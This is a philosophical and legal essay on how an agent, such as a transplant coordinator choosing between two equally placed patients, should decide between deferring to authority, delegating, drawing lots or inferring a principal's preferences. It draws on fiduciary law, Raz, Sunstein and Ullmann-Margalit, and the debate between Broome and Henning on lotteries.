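# Deciding for others: when an agent should defer, draw lots or infer preferences in allocating scarce goods

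## What it means to allocate on someone else's behalf

Allocating on someone else's behalf means deciding who gets a scarce good that is not one's own, while being accountable to another person or body for the decision. The subject draws on the law of trusts and agency, the philosophy of fairness and the theory of rational choice. For example, a transplant coordinator has one kidney and two patients, A and B, who do not differ in any relevant way. They are equally ill, match the organ equally well, have waited equally long, and have the same chance of a successful operation.

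The philosopher Henning opens *From Choice to Chance* with nearly the same case, in which two patients urgently need one donor organ. They are equally deserving, the transplant is equally likely to succeed for both, and the chooser has no special obligation to either patient. Henning asks whether the chooser must give each an equal chance. Unlike that chooser, the coordinator has an employer and instructions, so she has to consider what she owes to the people who gave her the choice as well as to A and B.

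### Principal, beneficiary, claimant, fiduciary

The principal is the person or body on whose behalf an agent decides. The coordinator's principal is the hospital. A claimant is anyone who stands to receive or lose the good, so A and B are claimants. A fiduciary is an agent who has discretion over another party's affairs and owes that party loyalty and care. Trustees, lawyers, doctors, company directors and parents are the usual examples. A beneficiary is a person whose interests a fiduciary must serve, whether or not that person gives the instructions.

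The legal theorist Miller, in *Justifying Fiduciary Duties*, defines a fiduciary relationship as one in which one party has discretionary power over significant practical interests of another. Miller uses "power" to mean authority, the right to take decisions that would ordinarily belong to someone else, rather than mere strength or influence. Usually the beneficiary grants that authority. Sometimes a third party does, such as the state or the settlor of a trust (the person who sets it up), and then the person who benefits is not the one who gave the instructions.

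A guardian with one ward has the simplest position. The ward is both principal and beneficiary, with no rival for the benefit of the guardian's decisions, although a court probably chose the guardian and the ward may be unable to give instructions. A trustee who holds money for three siblings has a harder job. The closest thing to a principal is the settlor, whose written terms the trustee carries out, though trust lawyers do not usually use that word. The siblings are the beneficiaries, and they are also rival claimants, because money spent on one is not available to the others.

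Now suppose an employer asks an assistant to pick which of two applicants gets the firm's only internship. The assistant must serve the employer's interests. The applicants are only claimants. The choice may matter far more to them than to the firm, but neither could accuse the assistant of disloyalty. A and B are more like the siblings if the coordinator owes loyalty to the patients, and more like the applicants if she owes it only to the hospital.

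A claimant in this wide sense need not have a claim as the philosopher John Broome uses the word. For Broome, a claim is a reason of fairness, a duty owed to the candidate personally to give them the good. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* gives the example of someone who needs an onion for dinner. They may have a claim on a neighbour they have helped in the past, but most people with onions owe them nothing. The case of A and B is hard because both do have claims, and the claims are equally strong.

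### What a fiduciary owes

Loyalty means using the power for the beneficiary, not oneself. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law for American states that the Kansas Judicial Council published with commentary, strictly requires a trustee to run the trust solely in the interests of the beneficiaries. A beneficiary can undo a trustee's purchase of trust property for personal use, even if the trustee acted in good faith and paid a fair price, unless the trust's terms, a court or the beneficiary had allowed it. Criddle and Fox-Decent (2016), in *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory*, draw the general lesson that good intentions are no defence to a conflict of interest. Even an honest coordinator should therefore leave the decision to a colleague if her brother is patient A.

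Not every fiduciary faces so strict a test. In a separate article, Miller distinguishes the sole-interest standard, which rules out all unauthorised conflicts, from a best-interest standard, which depends on how the fiduciary's conduct affects the beneficiary's interests. Loyalty also does not mean obedience to the beneficiary. According to the commentary to the Uniform Trust Code, the beneficiaries' interests are those the terms of the trust provide, not whatever the beneficiaries take them to be, so a loyal trustee may have to refuse a beneficiary's request.

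Care concerns how the fiduciary reaches a decision. Criddle and Fox-Decent describe it as a process of clarifying the problem, finding out which actions are permissible, weighing the case for and against each, and arriving at a rationale that a reasonable person could accept. Miller notes that lawyers disagree about whether this duty is distinctively fiduciary, since many people who are not fiduciaries must also act carefully. The coordinator has the duty either way, so she must read the files and check that A and B are equals before she treats them as equals, and tossing a coin without checking would be negligence.

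*Impartiality*, a section of the Illinois General Assembly's trust code, requires a trustee with two or more beneficiaries to act impartially and give due regard to their respective interests. The trustee need not give them equal shares but must treat them equitably in light of the trust's purposes and terms, so a settlor may favour one child. Likewise, if the hospital had a policy of putting children first, the coordinator could follow it without being partial.

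These duties rule out conduct such as taking bribes, favouring friends and deciding without opening the file, but they do not settle the choice between A and B. The coordinator has conflicting loyalties to A and B, finds on careful review that the two are alike, and must not prefer either without a reason.

### Whether public officials are fiduciaries

If the hospital belongs to the state, there is a prior dispute about whether the coordinator can be a fiduciary for A and B at all. Criddle and Fox-Decent think that public officials are fiduciaries for the people under their power because, like trustees and guardians, they hold discretion over the interests of others. They regard such power as domination unless its holder acts with due regard for the interests of those subject to it and takes their views into account. According to Leib and Kent, the English law of public office, which took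 definite form in the seventeenth century, often used the language of trust and guardianship in requiring officials to serve the public good and not their private interests. The idea also appears in practical ethics guidance, such as Santa Clara University's *Public Officials as Fiduciaries*, which lists care, loyalty, impartiality and accountability among an official's duties.

Endicott (2018), in *The Public Trust*, accepts part of this but rejects the general theory. A curator who rents out a museum's rooms for private profit does breach a fiduciary duty, but owes that duty to the museum. The museum has no private interest to set aside for its visitors' sake, because its interest is the public interest. Nor can the citizens of France wind up France and divide its property, as the beneficiaries of a trust sometimes can. Endicott concludes that officials hold power for the good of a community,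 and that they owe fiduciary duties to particular people only where the community needs someone to look after those people's interests, as with doctors in a national health service. By that reasoning, A's surgeon owes loyalty to A and B's surgeon to B, while the coordinator owes loyalty to the service and justice to both patients.

Others object that the public is too divided to be anyone's beneficiary. Williams (2020) argues that conscientious leaders of large, diverse groups cannot be fiduciaries of those they lead, and that believing otherwise harms the people that belief should protect. Jackson, in *Public and Private Fiduciaries*, gives the example of an elected prosecutor who campaigned on a promise to pursue white-collar crime to correct years of racially skewed prosecution, and who believes that impartiality demands this. A court with the power to enforce a fiduciary duty of impartiality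 could disagree, and a judge's view would then displace the one that voters chose.

Jackson's objection is strong where people disagree about ends, but weaker where two patients need one kidney, since their interests are easy to identify and directly opposed. Both camps would also forbid the coordinator to sell the kidney or steer it to a friend. They differ more over who could complain if she were careless. Endicott defends a 1941 English decision that denied a farmer damages from a flood board. The board's botched repairs left the land under water for six months, when competent work would have cleared it in days. Endicott argues that the board's duty to relieve floods was owed to the public, not to that farmer. English courts have been more willing to award damages where a public servant's role is clinical or professional, so a patient harmed by a careless transplant coordinator might or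 might not recover them.

### Four ways to settle the matter

The coordinator could use her own judgement, which draws on her training when patients differ in relevant ways. If they don't, she must either pick one for no reason or rely on a detail she had already dismissed as irrelevant, and either way she will have a poor explanation for whoever loses.

She could defer, letting someone else's decision, instruction or attitude settle the matter in place of her own judgement. She would ask the hospital's allocation committee and do as it decides, or apply a rule it has already set, even if she would have chosen differently. This works only if somebody has a view and the standing to impose it. A and B presumably each want the kidney, so she cannot defer to both, and if the committee tells her to use her discretion, she still has to choose how to allocate it.

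The agent could hold a fair lottery, designed to give each claimant an equal chance. A coin toss would do here, provided she commits to the result beforehand. Defenders of lotteries say that when she cannot give people with equal claims an equal share of the good, she can at least give them an equal chance of it.

Finally, she could infer what her principal would choose. Even if nobody at the hospital has considered A and B, the committee's written policies and past decisions may show how it would choose between them. If it has always broken ties in favour of the patient who lives further from a dialysis unit, she can check which patient lives further away. When the principal is a person who can no longer speak for themselves, deciding as they would have decided is called substituted judgement. Inference, like deference, puts the principal's view ahead of the agent's, but here the principal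 has not made the decision, so any mistake about what they would want is the agent's.

These methods can overlap. If the committee tells the coordinator to toss a coin, she defers by holding a lottery. She may also infer from its past decisions that it would want one. If nobody has told her which method to use, she has to use her own judgement to choose among them.

### Expected utility and objective functions

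Judgement sometimes takes the form of a calculation. An objective function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, which the agent then tries to make as large as possible. Suppose that the coordinator counts years of life gained. For either patient the transplant adds ten years if it works and none if it fails, and it works nine times in ten. She cannot know in advance which will happen, so she takes the average of the two numbers, weighted by their probabilities:

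0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

This average is the expected utility of giving the kidney to A, and the figure for B is the same. The numbers being averaged are called utilities, and they need not be years. Someone who cared much more about the first five years than about the next five would use different numbers. The arithmetic also doesn't settle whose numbers to use, and the hospital, the coordinator and the patients might each choose different ones.

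A coin toss gives A the kidney half the time and B the other half, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 9 = 9. A draw that favoured A by seventy to thirty would also come to 9. Piller points out that, in utility theory generally, any lottery between two options with the same utility also has that utility. A coordinator who only maximises expected utility therefore has no reason for or against tossing the coin. If the operation worked on B only eight times in ten, giving B the kidney would come to 8 and the coin toss to 8.5, so she would give it to A without a draw.

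The economist John Harsanyi based his defence of utilitarianism partly on the axiom that choices for a whole society should maximise expected utility, as an individual's should. Another economist, Peter Diamond, objected to that axiom in 1967. He argued that when more than one person's welfare is at stake, a lottery for a good can be better than giving it directly to one of them, because the lottery is fair, even though all the options have the same expected utility.

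## Handing the choice back, or declining to make it

A coordinator who finds no reason to favor either A or B may prefer not to choose. She could ask the hospital's committee and follow its orders, let A and B settle the matter themselves, apply a rule or queue that someone set up earlier, or do nothing.

If the committee orders her to give the kidney to A, the committee has made the decision and is responsible for its merits. She is responsible for carrying out the order competently and for what she told the committee beforehand. If she leaves B's latest blood test out of the file, she has influenced the result while appearing only to obey.

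If the coordinator lets A and B decide, and A freely gives way because B has small children, neither has a complaint against her. This works better for the trustee's three siblings, who can trade a piano for some paintings, than for two strangers who need the same organ. The patient who gives way may simply be more frightened, or less used to arguing with doctors. The coordinator would be responsible for whether both patients understood their prospects and whether either pressured the other. If both still want the kidney, she is left with the choice again.

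With a rule, the people who wrote it made the decision, perhaps years ago and without knowing any names. They are responsible for the rule, and she is responsible for applying it correctly. A queue is a rule of this kind. A patient's place in it depends on how early they saw a specialist, and therefore on things like living near one, even though the queue looks neutral because nobody compares the people in it. A and B have waited equally long, so a queue could separate them only by something like when a clerk entered their names, which would amount to a lottery nobody had designed.

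If she does nothing, nobody decides between A and B. A donated kidney stays usable for only about a day, and if it spoils, neither of them gets it. She is responsible for that because she could have prevented it.

### When an instruction replaces the agent's own reasons

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that an authoritative instruction replaces some of the reasons the agent would otherwise have weighed. He calls this pre-emption. In his example, two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, who should decide on the reasons that already apply to them, such as what they agreed and who broke the agreement. Once she has decided, they should act on her decision instead of those reasons. If they kept weighing the original reasons and treated her decision as just one more, they would still have a dispute.

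Pre-emption also prevents double counting. Suppose the committee prefers A because A has waited longer. If the coordinator adds the committee's verdict to her own list, which already includes waiting time, she counts waiting time twice.

Raz thinks that an agent should normally accept an authority if she will follow the reasons that apply to her better by obeying it than by relying on her own judgment. In cases where the two patients differ and one choice is right, suppose the committee is right 90% of the time and the coordinator 70%, and their mistakes are independent. If the coordinator obeys only when she agrees, she is acting on her own opinion every time and will be right in 70% of cases. In 100 cases, she and the committee would disagree in about 34, and the committee would be right in 27 of those. She does best by obeying even when she is fairly sure that the committee is wrong.

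Now suppose the committee tells her to give the kidney to A because A's family paid for the new wing. This is plainly unfair to B. Must she obey?

Raz's account gives the coordinator two ways to refuse. The first is that the committee's authority is limited. It may rank patients on medical grounds and under the hospital's published policy, but nobody gave it the authority to reward donors. The second depends on Raz's distinction between great mistakes and clear ones. In a long sum, an error of thousands may go unnoticed until someone redoes the addition, while a small error is obvious if the answer is a whole number and exactly one of the figures added was a fraction. Raz leaves open whether authority extends to clear mistakes. If it does not, pre-emption survives, because the agent can spot such a mistake without weighing everything afresh. Here, the coordinator can see that the committee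 is selling a place just by reading its memo.

Most unfair instructions are harder to recognise. If the committee's scoring formula gives B slightly too few points for a rare blood group, the coordinator could find this out only by redoing the committee's work, which she is probably worse at. On Raz's account, she should obey, or at most report her doubts and then obey. B may still have been wronged, because the account explains only when an order binds the person who receives it, and a binding order can be unfair to B. B's complaint would then be against the committee, whereas in the case of the new wing it would be against the coordinator too.

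### What it costs to avoid a decision

Agents also look for someone to instruct them. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1998) lists the strategies people adopt in advance to avoid an ordinary decision or make it easier. They may follow a rule, a routine or a presumption that special facts can rebut, take small, reversible steps, pick at random, or delegate.

These strategies differ in who has to think and when. Rules take a lot of thought to write but little to apply, so they suit a hospital that allocates hundreds of kidneys a year and often changes its staff. Delegation takes little thought from the person who delegates but may take a lot from the delegate. Picking arbitrarily, such as by tossing a coin, takes little thought from anyone, so one attraction of a lottery is the relief it gives the decider. Indecisive people and dysfunctional governments think hard both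 before and during the decision.

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit suggest that, as a first approximation, rational people choose among the strategies by minimising the sum of the cost of deciding and the cost of mistakes. The cost of deciding includes time, money, anxiety, unpopularity and guilt. Delegation makes sense when these burdens are heavy and a reliable delegate is available. But somebody must find and monitor the delegate, who may toss a coin or pass the job to a third person. Asking the principal can also be a burden, as when an AI assistant checks every detail with its user.

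Adding the burden of deciding to the harm from mistakes is easiest to accept when one person bears both. A diner who lets a friend order for him avoids the trouble of choosing and eats whatever comes. A coordinator who takes the file on top of the pile spares herself an anxious evening, but one of the patients suffers if she has missed a difference between them. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit recognise that these burdens may fall on different people, and they treat fairness as a separate concern. They think it is unfair, for example, if one parent leaves the other to deal alone with a child's drinking. They also worry about legislators who hand a judgement of values to "experts" whom voters cannot remove.

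An agent may hand off a decision solely to escape blame. The sixteenth-century jurist Jean Bodin defended independent judges partly because a king could then blame someone else when a necessary decision was unpopular. People make the same case for independent central banks. The argument is respectable if the decision is necessary and the judge or banker is likely to make it well. A hospital manager who sets up a committee only so that families will blame someone else shifts the blame without meeting those conditions.

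### Institutions that hide the choice

In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the American legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt went further and considered goods so important that every open method of rationing them violates some value the society holds. A market lets the rich outbid the poor, officials who publish their criteria have to state whose life matters more, and a lottery ignores differences that people care about. Calabresi and Bobbitt separate the decision about how much of a good to provide from the decision about who gets it, and they argue that societies often use this separation to avoid facing either decision. For example, once people treat the number of kidney machines as fixed, a death for lack of one looks like bad luck rather than the result of a budget decision.

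Another way to hide the choice is to give it to a body that does not have to explain itself. The model is a jury, whose members come from the community, give a verdict without reasons, and then disband. In the early 1960s, an anonymous lay committee in Seattle similarly chose which patients would get a place on the few dialysis machines then available. Many readers were appalled when journalists reported that the committee had considered such things as income and churchgoing. In 1972 Congress extended public insurance to most Americans with kidney failure. This largely removed the need to select patients for dialysis, but it did not help people who were dying of other diseases for lack of equally expensive treatment.

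Calabresi and Bobbitt see more than hypocrisy in this. A society that never admits that it lets some people die for lack of money may find it easier to keep believing that life is beyond price, and that belief does some good. But concealment is dishonest, and it protects prejudice as well as ideals. They expect societies to keep switching methods as the faults of each come to light. If nobody will tell B how the committee chose, B cannot show that it chose badly.

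### What trustees may leave to others

Family trustees, somewhat like juries, can usually keep their reasons private. Briggs (2008), in *Breakspear & Ors v Ackland & Anor*, explains that English courts have generally refused to make trustees give beneficiaries their reasons since a decision of 1851. Unless the trustees volunteer their reasons, a court will ask whether they deliberated honestly and fairly, but not whether they reached the right answer. Briggs, the judge in the case, thought the rule still served beneficiaries because it lets trustees make discreet enquiries, for instance about an illness the patient does not know about, and does not deter the relatives and friends who do the job unpaid.

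However, the trustees must have deliberated. Studer (2016), in *Modern trustee decision-making*, describes a Wiltshire farmer who set up a discretionary trust, under which the trustees choose who benefits, and made some family friends the trustees. They thought that their duties would begin only if something happened to him or his wife, and that reading the papers he asked them to sign would be prying. They had supposedly exercised their power in three deeds, but in *Turner v Turner* (1983) the judge, Mervyn Davies, found that they "merely signed when requested" and had decided nothing, so the deeds were void.

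Trustees may still listen to the settlor. Many settlors write a letter of wishes, which Briggs describes as non-binding requests for the trustees to take into account. According to Studer, the better view is that trustees must give such wishes serious weight, as long as the wishes do not displace their own judgement. He also describes an Isle of Man case in which a trustee company tried to follow the settlor's wishes but got them wrong. The settlor wanted 40 per cent of the fund set aside for his sons, but a representative of the company misunderstood him, and the company set aside 60 per cent. The court found that it had failed in its duty to find out what he really wanted.

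*Breakspear* itself includes an argument about signing on request. Basil Dunning, who was in effect the settlor, wanted his partner Patricia to be both a trustee and a beneficiary. A solicitor had her sign the deeds in the wrong order, so she became a trustee first and moments later joined in making herself a beneficiary, with a right to income after Basil's death. Trustees may not normally use their powers in their own favour. Her counsel argued that she had taken no part in the decision and "merely signed at Basil's request". Briggs rejected this as wrong in fact, because the solicitor had explained each deed to her and she had approved it. He also called it self-defeating, since the deeds would have failed if she had taken no part. She kept her right to income only because a clause in the settlement allowed such dealings when a disinterested trustee approved them.

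Relying on expert advice is different from handing over the decision. WLR Daily's *Pitt and another v Holt and another; Futter and another v Futter* (2013) reports that the Supreme Court held that trustees who act on apparently competent professional advice do not breach their duty merely because the advice turns out to be wrong. A trustee can therefore rely on a tax lawyer about tax, but must still decide which sibling gets the money.

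The coordinator has more freedom to defer than these trustees did because her hospital has kept the power to decide, whereas the farmer had given his away and could not take it back by putting papers in front of the trustees. If the hospital's committee has reserved hard cases for itself, her job requires her to send A and B to it. If the hospital's rules give the decision to her alone, perhaps to keep senior staff from favouring their friends, a telephone call from the director should carry about as much weight as a letter of wishes.

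### Patients who would rather not decide

Patients can usually accept or refuse treatment as they see fit, but some would rather not make the decision. Davies and Parker (2022), in *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries*, cite a survey of just over 2,000 Americans with chronic conditions, in which 69 per cent agreed that they preferred to leave decisions about their care to their doctor. In a larger meta-analysis, most patients wanted to share decisions, but 32 per cent wanted the doctor to decide. Another study found no correlation between wanting information and wanting to make the decision.

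Doctors already decide for such patients informally, which Davies and Parker think is risky. A patient who hears two options and a recommendation, and then says "You choose", may be accepting the recommendation or handing over the decision. They propose instead that a patient with the mental capacity to choose could formally appoint the doctor to make a particular decision. The doctor would have to learn what the patient values and decide in the patient's interests, and the patient could take the decision back at any time. Davies and Parker call this conditional control, as opposed to the active control of patients who make each decision themselves. It would require a change of practice in Britain, where, under the General Medical Council's guidance, nobody else could decide for an adult with capacity.

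Some philosophers would object that a patient who hands over a decision fails to act as an autonomous person. Robert Paul Wolff held that we should never do something just because an authority tells us to. Davies and Parker reply that nobody thinks less of people who appoint others to handle their legal and financial affairs, and that asking a friend to order for you at a restaurant isn't an admission of incompetence. Their reply is convincing for a single decision that the patient can take back. Davies and Parker agree that it would be worrying if someone handed over all or most of their important decisions.

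A more practical danger is that doctors will steer timid patients into giving up decisions they would have liked to make. Some doctors are biased against, for example, disabled or black patients, who could lose the choice and then have a worse one made for them. Davies and Parker suggest that a colleague, an ethics board or a relative should have to approve whenever a patient appoints a doctor to decide. This would help, but it adds a step to a procedure meant to relieve an exhausted patient.

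The scheme covers choices about the patient's own treatment. If A appoints her surgeon to decide whether she should have a transplant, the surgeon must decide for A's good, and is therefore the wrong person to decide between A and B.

### Who gets the blame

Agents who hand over a decision may be thinking of the claimant's interests or of their own reputation. Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham tried to separate these motives in *Passing the Buck* (2016), using experiments in which people faced choices for themselves or for somebody else. Participants were more inclined to hand over choices that affected somebody else, especially when all the options were unattractive. Their wish to avoid responsibility and blame explained this better than a hope that whoever took over would choose well.

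In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether delegating a decision really shifts the blame, with 149 participants at a German university. Each participant solved ten visual puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's bonus. The agent was another participant for 76 of them and an algorithm for the other 73. The algorithm made errors at the same rate as the people in the room. A computer then drew one puzzle, and the recipient got the bonus if the answer to it was right.

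The people whose bonus was at stake could raise or cut the decider's pay by up to 40 units, worth four euros. They named an amount for each possible case before knowing what had happened. These were the average rewards:

| Agent available | Own work, failure | Delegated, failure | Own work, success | Delegated, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 7.29 | 8.26 | 20.28 | 20.94 |
| Machine | 8.53 | 12.96 | 23.78 | 27.00 |

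After a failure, people who had delegated to a machine received 4.43 units more than people who had relied on their own work, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.041). For people who had delegated to a human, the difference was 0.97 units and could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that deciders can shift blame to a machine but not to another person.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the tests compare delegating with not delegating within each group, but don't test whether the machine gap is larger than the human one. Those who delegated to a machine also received 3.22 units more after a success, a difference that was not significant but is not much smaller than 4.43. Perhaps participants simply approved of using the algorithm, whatever the outcome. The experiment measured what other people paid, so it cannot show whether the deciders felt less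 guilty.

Other results are mixed. Feier and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people did shift blame to a human intermediary, even one with no real power. They also cite a study by Strobel and Kirchkamp that found no significant change in feelings of guilt or responsibility when people shared a decision with a machine instead of a person. Feier and colleagues say that others need to replicate their own finding, both in and outside the laboratory.

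Their participants do not seem to have been trying to avoid blame. Fifty-six per cent delegated to the machine and 46 per cent to a human, a difference that chance could explain. Those who thought they had made more mistakes were more likely to delegate, which is a good reason to do so. But they had little to fear from a stranger who had lost a small bonus. A coordinator who has to phone B's family is under more pressure, and Steffel and her co-authors' results suggest she would feel it most when every option is bad.

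### When declining is itself a choice

Courts have not excused trustees merely because they did nothing. Studer describes a 1947 Australian case in which a will allowed an executor to give a company time to repay a debt. The company missed its instalments, the executor let the debt stand, and in 1938 the company went into liquidation and the whole sum was lost. The executor relied on a statute that protected trustees who gave debtors time in good faith. The High Court held that the statute protected only trustees who had actively decided to wait, not those who had just left things alone.

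Refusing to consider one person can also be a breach. In a 1918 English case, a mother had the power to advance trust money to her daughter but declined because the daughter had married without her consent. Studer cites this as an example of opposition so personal that it may amount to a refusal to consider the matter.

Declining to choose is therefore a choice that a person must answer for when she has the power to decide, has time to act, and knows or should know what will happen if she doesn't. Suppose that under the hospital's system an unallocated kidney goes at midnight to whoever is first in alphabetical order. A coordinator who knows this and goes home at eleven has given the kidney to A. If the system has no such default and the kidney spoils, she has treated A and B equally, but only by depriving one of them of a transplant that would have left the other no worse off.

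Waiting can be justified if the agent will know more later. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit describe delay as delegation to one's future self. If a laboratory will report in two hours whether B has an infection, the coordinator should wait for the result. If no new information is coming, she will face the same choice later with less time to arrange the operation.

Stepping aside can be justified too. The coordinator whose brother is patient A ought to decline, but she still has to find a colleague who can decide, hand over everything she knows about both patients, and make sure the colleague has taken the case before the kidney is too old to use.

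## Drawing lots between equal claims

Suppose the coordinator has nobody to hand the case to. She has read both files, had a colleague check them, and still finds A and B equal. She could toss a coin, or she could ring A's ward because A's file is on top. Many philosophers and economists accept what Henning calls the Lottery Requirement, which says that whoever decides a case like this is morally obliged to hold a fair lottery. Henning does not object to lotteries, but thinks that nobody has yet shown them to be obligatory, and that someone who just picks may have done nothing wrong.

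### Equal chances as a substitute for equal shares

The best-known argument for the requirement is Broome's. He starts by distinguishing claims, which are owed to a particular person, from other reasons. If A were close to finishing a useful invention, that would be a reason to save her, but it would not give her a claim. The coordinator can weigh these other reasons against each other and act on the heaviest. Claims also call for fairness, which for Broome means satisfying them in proportion to their strength.

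Equal claims therefore call for equal satisfaction. Piller quotes Broome as holding that fairness is perfect when all the candidates get the same amount, even if they all get nothing. By that standard, letting the kidney spoil would be perfectly fair, though fairness is not all that matters. If the coordinator gives the kidney to one candidate, she satisfies one claim completely and an equal claim not at all. Broome thinks a lottery makes this less unfair, because an equal chance gives each candidate "a sort of surrogate satisfaction". *Selecting people randomly* (Broome 1984) also argues that a utilitarian approach cannot adequately explain when fairness calls for a random choice.

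The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager made a similar argument in *Just Lotteries* (1988). A kidney can't be usefully divided, but the coordinator can divide the prospect of getting one by giving A and B a 50% chance each. In their view, a lottery is the only way to divide such a good equally.

Saunders (2008), in *The Equality of Lotteries*, defended drawing lots between equal claims after Brighton and Hove council caused an outcry by allocating school places by lot. He compares lotteries with selection on some criterion and with auctions. If the criterion is relevant, the claims were not equal, and if it is irrelevant, using it is unjust to the loser. An auction favours the rich. That leaves the lottery, which gives everyone a chance. "I believe the chance of a benefit is itself a benefit", Saunders writes, since almost everyone would rather have a chance than none.

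Henning agrees that people reasonably prefer a chance to no chance, but denies that this makes the chance a benefit. Suppose several hungry people want one can of food. The organiser could give everyone a can opener and then allocate the can, or allocate the can with an opener attached. Under the first procedure, each person has reason to want an opener, since they may need it. But nobody has a reason to prefer that procedure, and telling the losers that at least they got an opener would be a mean joke. Likewise, if there is going to be a lottery, B wants a chance in it, but this does not show that B is better off with a lottery than with some other procedure.

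To test this, Henning imagines two procedures. In one, the rescuer holds a fair lottery between A and B. In the other, the rescuer saves the person whose name was written on a piece of paper earlier, without a lottery. B thinks either name is equally likely to be on the paper. Henning asks whether B should hope for the lottery.

Suppose survival is worth 100 to B and death 0. Each procedure gives B a 50% prospect of survival, so each is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to B. If the chance in the lottery were also a benefit in itself, worth 2, say, the lottery would be worth 52. But that counts the chance of survival twice, because the 50 already includes it. Now suppose B comes to think it 51% likely that the paper has B's name on it. The paper is then worth 51, so B should still hope for the lottery at 52, despite thinking it more dangerous and caring only about surviving. Henning calls this a "nonsense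 possibility".

The supposed benefit of having a chance also disappears once the draw is over. Suppose B loses the toss, and the authorities then consider voiding it and holding another draw in which B's chance would be lower. B would be foolish to object that this takes away the half chance B had before, because any new chance is better than having lost.

Saunders wrote before Henning, but his view provides a possible reply. He thinks a lottery is fair so long as the claimants have no good reason to think one result more likely. It makes no difference if someone has already tossed the coin and covered it, or if the coin is biased and nobody knows which way. By that standard, the name on the paper is a lottery too, and B gets the same benefit from both procedures. Henning answers that A and B could then never be mistaken in thinking a lottery fair, and that being left ignorant is a poor substitute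 for being rescued.

A defender of Broome would do better to give up the idea that chances are benefits. For Broome, fairness depends on how A's treatment compares with B's, so equal treatment can matter even if it benefits neither of them. But the defender then has to explain why people with equal claims to a kidney should get equal chances, rather than equal amounts of something else, such as attention to their files. Surrogate satisfaction was meant to explain this, but Henning's cases seriously weaken that explanation.

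### Keeping bad reasons out

Other defenders of lotteries care less about what A and B receive than about how the coordinator decides, and might think that tossing a coin shows equal concern for both patients. Henning thinks this is confused when only one can live. If each unit of a drug adds one percentage point to a patient's chance of a cure, a doctor with 100 units could give A and B 50 each and hope that both recover, which would happen a quarter of the time. But any chance that A gets the kidney is a chance that B does not, so nobody can wish both patients well in the draw.

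More plausibly, the coordinator must be impartial. In *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), the political theorist Peter Stone argues that lotteries are valuable when it is important to keep bad reasons out of a decision, because a lottery settles the matter "on the basis of no reasons". He and others call this the sanitising effect. A coordinator who tosses a coin cannot favour A because A is white or reminds her of her sister.

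Henning's main objection is that other procedures keep bad reasons out just as well without giving equal chances. In an example adapted from Kornhauser and Sager, the rescuer rolls a 365-sided die, with a side for each day of the year, and saves whoever has the next birthday after the day that comes up. If A's birthday is a week before B's, B has only a 7 in 365 chance of being saved, or about 2%. Yet a rescuer who does not know the birthdays cannot favour anyone. She could also save whoever blinks next, or just pick, as people do when they ask one stranger in a crowd for the time. Henning would accept picking even if psychologists later found that the rescuer nearly always picks the person in the brightest shirt, because the rescuer does not think that bright shirts make people more worth saving.

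A lottery can also exclude bad reasons without giving everyone a real chance. Suppose everyone believes a coin is fair, but after the toss scientists show that it was so heavily biased that the loser never really had a chance. Bad reasons played no part in the choice, so on the sanitising account the loser has no complaint. Many people who favour lotteries would disagree, which suggests that they want more than impartiality.

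But the coordinator may have prejudices she doesn't know about, so she can't be sure that she is merely picking. Henning replies that such prejudices would also affect how she judges the patients' claims. A sexist coordinator would probably underrate the woman's claim and never see the two patients as equals. If the danger of prejudice is great enough to forbid picking, she can't be trusted to recognise a tie either, and would have to draw lots even between patients whose claims seem very unequal.

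Stone's view is less extreme. Fumagalli (2021) reports in *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources* that Stone would use lotteries only after reasons have guided the decision to the "right" extent, and where the danger from bad reasons outweighs the help from good ones. Fumagalli objects that this does not specify the right extent. In a transplant unit, though, a colleague can check the judgement that A and B are equal, because it rests on blood tests and waiting times, whereas a pick between them leaves nothing to check. Henning thinks it naive to rely on this, because racists have misjudged plain facts for centuries. He is right that the check is imperfect, but that is a poor reason to leave the final choice unchecked.

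Stone's supporters could also say that blinking, birthdays and picking are all lotteries in a broad sense, because they are arbitrary. Henning thinks this reply keeps the requirement to use a lottery only by making it trivial. If there are no good reasons to prefer either patient, and the coordinator avoids bad reasons, her choice will be arbitrary, but it doesn't follow that she has a duty to choose arbitrarily. Similarly, she will save no more than one patient, but nobody thinks she has a duty to save no more than one.

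### What A and B would agree to

A lottery has a different kind of authority when people have agreed to it. If two people with equal claims to a shared car agree to toss a coin for it, the loser no longer has an equal claim and has to let the winner take it. A lottery might change A's and B's claims in the same way, so that the coordinator no longer wrongs the one she turns down.

If A and B are both awake and freely agree to a toss, this works. But a rescuer usually can't ask two people in the water, and each might demand to be saved. The requirement therefore has to depend on consent that people ought to give, whether or not they do. Henning looks for a reason they ought to give it. Appealing to the fairness of lotteries would be circular, because the argument is meant to establish that fairness. The people sharing the car have a practical reason to agree, because otherwise they would go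 on arguing, but a rescuer alone at the wheel of the lifeboat can settle the matter by steering toward one person.

Perhaps A and B should agree to a lottery because each fears a worse chance without one. This would explain why the odds should be even, since the standard theories of bargaining give equal odds to people in the same position. But it doesn't explain why both of them should expect the odds to be against them without a lottery. Defenders of the lottery requirement also think it is wrong to save anyone without a lottery, so on their view, people who accept one from fear are giving in to the threat of a wrong. Henning compares them to someone who permits a beating for fear of something worse. Some people dislike not knowing their odds and would choose a known 50% chance over an unknown one. That preference may be reasonable, but nobody is obliged to have it.

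Saunders relies on reasonable rejection instead of consent, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Anyone with an equal claim could reasonably reject a procedure that gave them a smaller chance than the others, but nobody would have grounds to reject a fair lottery. Saunders's example is a school that always breaks ties in favour of white children. Someone who did not yet know their own colour might see this as a kind of lottery, but a black child could not be expected to accept it. The argument is convincing for the school, although Henning can say the school is wrong because its reasons are bad. It is less convincing for a rescuer who chooses by birthday, because B can reasonably reject that procedure only if having a smaller chance is a complaint in itself, which Henning disputes.

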